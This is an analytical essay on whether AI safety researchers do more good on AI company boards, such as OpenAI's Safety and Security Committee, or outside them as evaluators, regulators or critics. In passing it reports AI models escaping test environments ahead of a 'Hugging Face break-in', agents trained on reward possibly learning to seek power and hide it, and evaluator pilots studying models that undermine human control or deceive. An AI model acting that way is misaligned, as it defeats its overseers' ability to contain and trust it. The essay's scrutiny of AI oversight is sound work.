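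His interviews show a clearer pattern, in which he discusses AI's risks but not the SSC's decisions. In November 2025 he talked with O'Brien about many dangers, including whether an AI agent could leak data after reading malicious text on the internet, and said that very few people had anticipated "the explosion of risks" now emerging. But he declined to say whether the SSC had ever held back a release. He answered only when under oath the following May, describing two requests for a delay.

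The answer made OpenAI look more careful, so Kolter probably did not keep quiet to protect the company from embarrassment. He may have been following the rules. One or both delays may also have come after the interview, in which case a truthful answer in November would have been less flattering. Either way, the testimony did OpenAI no obvious harm, and the company could have let him give the number earlier.

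OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, so Kolter could discuss the published facts without revealing a secret. He does not appear to have done so, and OpenAI's press office has spoken for his committee. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported that the company did not respond to specific questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level in its own risk policy, and gave only its standard statement about the committee's oversight.

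Kolter's silence has several possible explanations. His lawyers may well have told him to say nothing. Several states were asking questions, and California later sued, so a casual remark by the chair of the SSC could have become evidence. He may also have thought that speaking would make OpenAI's staff less frank with him, or he may have been satisfied with the company's response.

Whichever is true, the public lost an independent opinion from Kolter. He is an expert on getting AI models to break their rules, and he would have been an obvious person for journalists to call after the break-in. Other experts could explain the attack, but few knew as much as he did about how OpenAI tests its models, and he knew that largely because of his seat.

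### Christiano's statement on joining

When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he said publicly that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but warned that these were rough personal estimates.

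Christiano reasoned that AI may soon do AI research without human help. OpenAI had predicted this could be possible within 18 months, and he thought it might take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement could then produce better automated researchers, which would make further improvements. He thought six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in almost a decade. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach some agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

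Few companies would choose to welcome a new director with a statement like Christiano's, and it is good evidence that OpenAI did not require his silence in exchange for the seat. But he published it as he arrived, before he had taken part in any committee decision he might later want to criticise. He also declined to criticise or endorse OpenAI's own safety practices. Like Kolter in interviews, he was franker about the industry as a whole than about the company.

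Christiano wanted the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is a demanding standard for a member of such a private committee. He also wrote that companies should slow development where necessary. If OpenAI does not slow down when the risk seems to be rising, people can now fairly ask him whether he still holds that view.

### Do the seats protect employees who dissent?

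A safety researcher on the board could help employees speak up by giving them someone to approach who understands the problem and outranks their managers. But at OpenAI, some employees who went to the board or the executives said they got little protection.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling more powerful future systems until the company fired him in April 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses the account Aschenbrenner later gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Aschenbrenner said that in 2023, after a serious security incident, he sent some of the directors a memo about OpenAI's weak security. According to him, the directors pressed managers about it, the managers were angry that he had gone to the board, and he received a formal warning. He also said that OpenAI gave the memo as a major reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that he left because he had raised concerns.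 If his account is right, the directors took the memo seriously but could not protect him.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI had just dropped exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

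Anonymous channels don't help if the warnings go to someone who wants to meet a deadline. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said nobody added any security measures. It is not publicly known whether anyone forwarded the emails to the Safety and Security Committee. Two specialists on the committee would have been well placed to understand them, but Kolter was the only specialist on it at the time.

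### The October firings

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

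On 8 October they published a letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies with safety duties. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information for a news article about OpenAI's less monitorable models and said the article had damaged their own work. Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because IT had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and had reported it within minutes.

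OpenAI replied the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that OpenAI called its investigation thorough.

The two sides disagree about why the three were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and it did not link their dismissal to METR or the break-in. OpenAI has not published the details. Companies have good reasons to enforce rules on confidential information, and the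 three may have broken some. But OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear which conversations with outside evaluators are allowed, and employees need to know that before deciding whether to call one.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, set clear rules for working with outside safety groups, and circulate the letter among its staff. They did not ask the committee to investigate or reverse the firings.

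The SSC does not appear to have replied publicly. It may have replied privately, and it would be right not to discuss personnel files in the press. The outcome of the first request looks disappointing so far. In September, Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but in November NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme seemed much more restrictive.

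Balesni's case is the most relevant to the value of board seats. If he did discuss his work with directors, their knowledge of it did not save his job. It isn't clear whether those directors sat on the Safety and Security Committee, tried to help him or knew about everything OpenAI accused him of. But other employees have good reason to conclude that talking to directors won't protect them.

That is bad for the SSC, which has no known staff of its own and needs employees to tell it when something goes wrong. The committee could ask an outside lawyer to compare the three cases with how OpenAI has treated other employees who shared similar information. It could then publish the conclusion without personal details, along with rules on what safety staff may tell METR and who must approve it.

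### The case for confidentiality

Defenders of quiet directors say that people argue more honestly in private. A manager may admit that a test went badly if the admission will stay confidential, and a director can change position without looking weak. On this view, Kolter might be the most persistent critic in every meeting without outsiders knowing.

The US Federal Reserve provides a useful test of this argument. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, it agreed to publish transcripts of the meetings where officials set interest rates, after a five-year delay. Most officials had not known the transcripts existed. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that officials became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew the public would eventually read what they said.

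Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the wording of the same discussions. They found that publicity made less experienced officials more inclined to conform but also made them prepare better, and the preparation seemed to matter more. So defenders of secrecy are right that publicity can discourage dissent, but it doesn't follow that secrecy leads to better decisions.

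The Federal Reserve also announces its decisions immediately, along with who voted against them, and its officials regularly give speeches explaining their own views. OpenAI could do the same without publishing the SSC's discussions. Publishing a yearly count of the delays the SSC requested would not discourage a manager from admitting a mistake in a meeting.

Toner's experience is better evidence that public silence can be justified. She criticised OpenAI publicly, and it damaged her relationship with the chief executive she was supposed to oversee. A director who expects the same reaction might reasonably save the argument for the boardroom. But arguing in private works only if managers listen, and the research on Chinese boards suggests that dissent has an effect mainly when outsiders learn of it.

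### How to tell influence from acquiescence

The best evidence would be dated documents from before and after the committee became involved, including the managers' original launch plan, the members' questions and the final decision. If plans often changed after a member's question, in ways the safety staff had not already proposed, the member had influence. If the committee received hundreds of pages of test results and approved the launch the same afternoon without asking anything, its members were probably going along with management.

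The committee could also create better evidence. Before each major model is released, every member could write a short opinion on what worries them about it and what would change their mind. An outside law firm could keep the opinions sealed for two years, then publish them without any security details. Members could not falsely claim afterwards that they had seen a problem coming, and those who had argued hard in private would get credit for it.

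People can only detect a change in a researcher's outlook if they have a record of what the researcher thought at the start. Christiano has provided one with his estimates for one year and three years. If his estimate falls sharply in 2027 while those of similar researchers without seats stay the same, he may have learned something reassuring inside OpenAI, or he may have absorbed the company's way of thinking. He could help people judge which by explaining what evidence changed his mind.

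An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff could also provide evidence. METR or another outside group could run it and publish the totals. The questions could cover whether staff know how to reach the SSC, whether they would report a serious problem to it, and what they think would happen to them if they did. If most would hesitate to contact the committee, its members may not be hearing the warnings they would need to argue about in private.

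## Can a safety researcher do more inside a company or outside it?

A safety researcher can probably do more inside a company if the seat brings power over releases, early news of accidents and freedom to speak, and more outside it otherwise. The best-known advice is hard to compare because it is meant for different people. Yoshua Bengio urged employees who build models to leave, whereas Paul Christiano took a part-time seat overseeing them.

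### Why Christiano joined

Christiano had doubts about the whole industry's safety, but he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 because he believed the risk of losing control of AI could fall significantly if OpenAI "rises to the occasion".

He expects that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without much better alignment methods, humanity will permanently lose control of it and most people could die. Reducing that risk to an acceptable level would take agreement within and between countries, which no company's board can deliver. But he thinks a leading developer can do a lot alone by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down where necessary, publishing evidence about the risks and working towards safety standards that its rivals share.

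Christiano said that joining was not an endorsement, but he also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking these issues. That reads a little like an endorsement, and it falls short of his own standard because outsiders can't verify it.

The press disagreed about what Paul Christiano's appointment meant. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration*, took it as proof that OpenAI was starting to take AI safety seriously. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called it a very political signal and not a reassuring one, since OpenAI was under attack over its safety procedures. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit.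 But he has no vote at OpenAI Group, so some readers will have overestimated his power.

### What he has said since

Christiano was much blunter two months later in *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He said the risk of AI taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if the industry did not slow down.

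In September, the OpenAI board member had put the one-year risk of AI takeover at 4%. His later estimate of about 10% may be a smaller change than it looks, because he was speaking loosely and 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that recent events had affected the board member's view, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

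Christiano also wanted AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft. If a company slowed down for safety after an adversary had stolen its methods, the adversary could carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to systems at OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly a year.

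He also told Patel that the industry's risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect when things started to go wrong. Even as a comment about the industry, that is a serious admission from a member of OpenAI's safety committee.

Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people shared his view on pausing. He said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say where anyone stood.

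Christiano has come as close to criticising OpenAI in public as any director since Toner, so a board seat evidently does not have to silence its holder. The seat may even have helped him get attention, because Constantin's headline introduced him as an OpenAI board member. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, found Christiano's picture of the danger remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016, except in its timing. Mowshowitz also thought developers were unlikely to slow down significantly. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any halt to its work on algorithms.

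### Bengio's case for leaving

Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create deep learning, the method behind today's AI. On 8 October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at those companies, some of whom he had trained. In it, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. After ChatGPT appeared, he could no longer believe this, and he asks his readers whether they are fooling themselves in the same way.

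He accepts that there are reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Bengio also doesn't think that worry among people at the top has solved the problem. When he briefed the UN Security Council on the recent AI incidents, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. Yet in his view the companies have given safety research less priority while pushing relentlessly towards AI that improves itself. They say the United States must build it before China does, and each company says it must build it before its less responsible rivals do. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely.

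His alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, but he wrote that it and similar groups lack time and people. He is therefore recruiting from the companies he criticises, which is a reason to read the letter with some care. But he presumably founded LawZero because he already held these views.

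The letter is weakest on what would happen at the companies after employees left. If only the most worried left, those who remained might be less careful, and managers could hire replacements. A large group leaving together would be harder to ignore. OpenAI's staff showed how powerful the threat of a mass departure can be in 2023, although they used it to bring Altman back.

Much of Bengio's argument applies less to outside directors. They don't build models, so resigning takes no labour away from the race. A director can usually keep an outside job, as Zico Kolter has at Carnegie Mellon. The SSC's members must consider only the mission in safety decisions, so making a model easier to ship is not part of their task.

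The warning about self-deception does apply to directors, since one who has approved several launches has a strong reason to believe that they were safe. The main advantage Bengio sees in staying is also smaller for directors, who visit part-time and rely on what managers show them. A director persuaded by the letter would have less reason than an engineer to resign immediately, but good reason to write down now what would make them resign later.

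### The case for working inside

Joe Carlsmith wrote about AI risk at Open Philanthropy for several years before leaving in 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he defended the move but agreed with much of what critics say. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He also thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk and that Anthropic had no adequate plan for building superintelligence.

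One objection to Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is that the company makes the world more dangerous by speeding up the AI race. Carlsmith thought the company was probably good on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. But he did not think this settled whether he should work there, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation.

Others argue that people who want to restrain AI companies should work outside them. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but thought someone also had to work out how to make AI safe, since a pause is largely meant to allow time for that research. He added that companies can also support restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger or backing regulation.

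Carlsmith had a weaker answer to the worry that Anthropic was hiring too much of the field's talent. If most safety researchers work for one company, they may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise it. He called this a real concern and accepted that he was adding to it.

Carlsmith also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race, and wished he were more confident that it would. Readers of the LessWrong copy of his essay asked what conditions would justify that. One quoted Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member who now works at Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause would accomplish. It might persuade governments and rivals to act, or rivals might dismiss it and carry on.

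Bengio and Karnofsky disagree about whether other companies would follow if a leading company stopped alone. No leading company has done so for long enough to show who is right. Directors face the same uncertainty whenever managers tell them that a delay would only help a less careful competitor.

Another reader objected to Carlsmith taking shares in Anthropic, because someone who judges whether an AI is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly so he could donate money and partly for his family and his own freedom, and to give them up if he later decided he should. Directors can avoid the problem more easily, since a company can appoint them without giving them shares, as Anthropic does with its trustees.

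Carlsmith joined Anthropic mainly to do work he could do only there. A director doesn't design Claude's character or run experiments, so the case for a board seat depends much more on whether they can change the company's decisions.

### Toner and McCauley's case for regulation

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board and came away doubting that board seats were enough. In their 2024 essay for The Economist, they argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They thought it had failed, so they wanted governments to start building effective rules immediately. They also warned against letting the leading companies write those rules, which could burden smaller competitors and protect the firms already ahead.

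One board's failure is limited evidence for such a general conclusion, especially since its directors handled the decisive vote badly. A better-prepared board, or one with its own source of money, might do better. Still, later events mostly support Toner and McCauley. The SSC's powers became harder to remove because two state attorneys general insisted on it, and California's later lawsuit did not require the committee to agree that anything had gone wrong.

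Bengio favours regulation too but does not expect enough of it in time. If he is right, company boards will keep making important decisions for some years, so it matters who sits on them. Researchers who take a seat can still argue for laws, and Christiano called for international coordination in the statement that announced his appointment.

### Independent evaluation

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and planned to join the independent evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thought just holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. But companies that agreed with each other to show restraint could face antitrust lawsuits, and he doubted politicians would act while only the companies could see how advanced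 their models were.

Benton warned that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety policies against minimum standards.

Outside evaluators have often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo argued that evaluators need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

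Anthropic promised evaluators that access, and Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its rules cover conflicts of interest, how to resolve disputes, when assessors can publish, and their conversations with employees.

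Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months as part of a pilot, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models do this when OpenAI uses them internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

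The pilot is real progress, but it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. NPR reported that researchers worried the programme would not be enough, and Apollo describes its access as "scoped", meaning limited to agreed areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, without mentioning that stronger pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to the fuller access Altman had described.

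The accord has also led six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled the standards they should apply. It isn't clear whether the public will see what they find, or whether OpenAI expects its four assessors to count towards this commitment.

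As an evaluator, Apollo can spend months studying a model and publish what it learns, but it can't stop a launch. The directors on the SSC have that power, though the committee publishes almost nothing. OpenAI could combine these strengths by sending evaluators' findings directly to the committee, before managers edit or summarise them.

Evaluators' access also depends on the company. A dissatisfied company can let a pilot expire, much as Google let DeepMind Health's review panel end. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism, so evaluators face some of the same risk of co-optation as board members.

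### Government, testimony and public criticism

Government researchers can compare models from several companies and advise the officials who write the rules. Governments can also compel action in ways that evaluators cannot, as California is trying to do in court. But governments have incomplete knowledge because companies don't have to tell them about every serious incident. People with the right skills are also scarce, so an appointment that strengthens a company's oversight can weaken the government's, as happened when Christiano recused himself from the government's model evaluations.

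Court testimony can reveal facts that nobody has disclosed voluntarily, such as the SSC's two requests for a delay. But courts usually hear about decisions long after anyone could change them. Speaking to lawmakers or the UN Security Council is quicker, though the speaker can't make a company hand over its documents.

Public criticism can work very quickly. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, helped by company chiefs' own calls for a slowdown. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this resignation differed from earlier ones because key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might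 be racing towards catastrophe.

Coxon had no board seat, but his departure attracted far more attention than any trustee's departure from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is much harder to show that his departure changed what any company did. His warning was credible partly because he had worked at Anthropic, and the same is true of Benton. Some of the most effective outsiders may be people who first worked inside a company and left while they could still explain why.

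*OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, went further. It argued that safety researchers had avoided criticising OpenAI to stay on good terms with the company, that they could no longer influence it from the inside, and that outsiders should increase the pressure. Kolter's testimony suggests that the post was too pessimistic about inside influence. Its claim that researchers held back criticism is harder to dismiss, given how little Kolter has said about the break-in.

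### A worked example

The benefit of a seat can be estimated by multiplying the chance that the researcher changes an important decision by the harm this would avoid. The seat's net value is that benefit minus the harm from any undeserved trust the company gains and minus the good the researcher would otherwise have done outside. The numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

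| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing an important decision in three years | 5% | 2% |
| Harm avoided if the decision changes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected benefit | 50 | 20 |
| Cost of added legitimacy | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of lost outside work | 10 | 10 |
| **Value of the seat** | **+20** | **−10** |

The estimated harm from lending the company legitimacy is based on an assumed one-percentage-point increase, due to the researcher's presence, in the chance that officials drop a rule that would have prevented 2,000 units of harm. The estimated loss from giving up outside work is based on an assumed 2% chance that the same person, working elsewhere, would have prevented 500 units.

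The two cases differ only in the chance of changing a decision, and the seat breaks even at 3%. Nobody could tell whether that chance was 2% or 5% by watching a single director for three years, because either way the most likely result is that no important decision changes. Two well-informed people could therefore disagree about whether to take the seat without either making an obvious mistake.

Kolter's two delays suggest that he had a good chance of changing something, but they don't show how much harm the changes avoided. If each delay prevented 5 units of harm, the total would be 10, which is less than the losses in the table. If one of them stopped a disastrous launch, it would outweigh those losses many times over.

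The calculation also depends on who would take the seat otherwise. If the next candidate is equally respected and has a 4% chance of changing the decision, the company gains the same trust either way. The first researcher raises the chance by only one percentage point, worth 10 units, which just offsets the lost outside work.

High stakes alone don't settle whether to take a board seat, though some people take one because they think the stakes are enormous. If AI is a hundred times more dangerous than the table assumes, a bad launch and a missing regulation each do a hundred times more harm, and good outside work becomes a hundred times more valuable. Every figure grows by the same factor, so the answer stays positive or negative as before.

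### Terms to ask for

A researcher can improve these odds by negotiating before accepting, when the company most wants the appointment. Carlsmith did this before joining Anthropic as an employee. They agreed that he would need the company's approval only for public writing about his work there. He could write about anything else as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He said that if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. A director needs to ask for more than Carlsmith did, and past failures suggest what to ask for.

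The most urgent term is prompt notice of incidents. OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and its Safety and Security Committee may have known nothing about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The company should agree that staff will tell the committee within 24 hours when a model gets out of a test environment or misses a required review.

These reports should not have to go through the chief executive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on a tense call after Altman's dismissal in 2023. The directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall saying this but did not deny it. Whoever was right, directors who distrust the chief executive need another way to find out what is happening.

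The researcher should also ask for staff, which the SSC is not known to have. Two full-time investigators chosen by the committee would cost OpenAI very little. If the company refused even that, the researcher would learn something about how it viewed the role.

The public did not learn of Kolter's delays until he testified. The committee could address this secrecy by publishing a yearly list of the launches it had delayed and the dates on which it learned of serious incidents. OpenAI already allows Apollo, a visiting evaluator, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and it would be odd to give a director less freedom.

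Senior OpenAI leaders discussed removing Toner after she published a paper that criticised the company, so protection from removal matters. A researcher could ask for a fixed three-year term, with removal only for serious misconduct and with a written explanation to the state attorney general. The protection would need to cover the committee seat as well as the board seat. Otherwise, the other directors could keep a researcher they found troublesome on the board but give the committee seat to someone else.

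Finally, the researcher needs to be free to explain a resignation. OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged departing staff from criticising the company, whereas Axon's advisers could explain their reasons as they resigned. A director's contract should allow a public explanation within a week of leaving, with only security details and private information about employees removed. An outside lawyer acceptable to both sides should settle any dispute over what to remove, because the company could otherwise cut the reason for the resignation.
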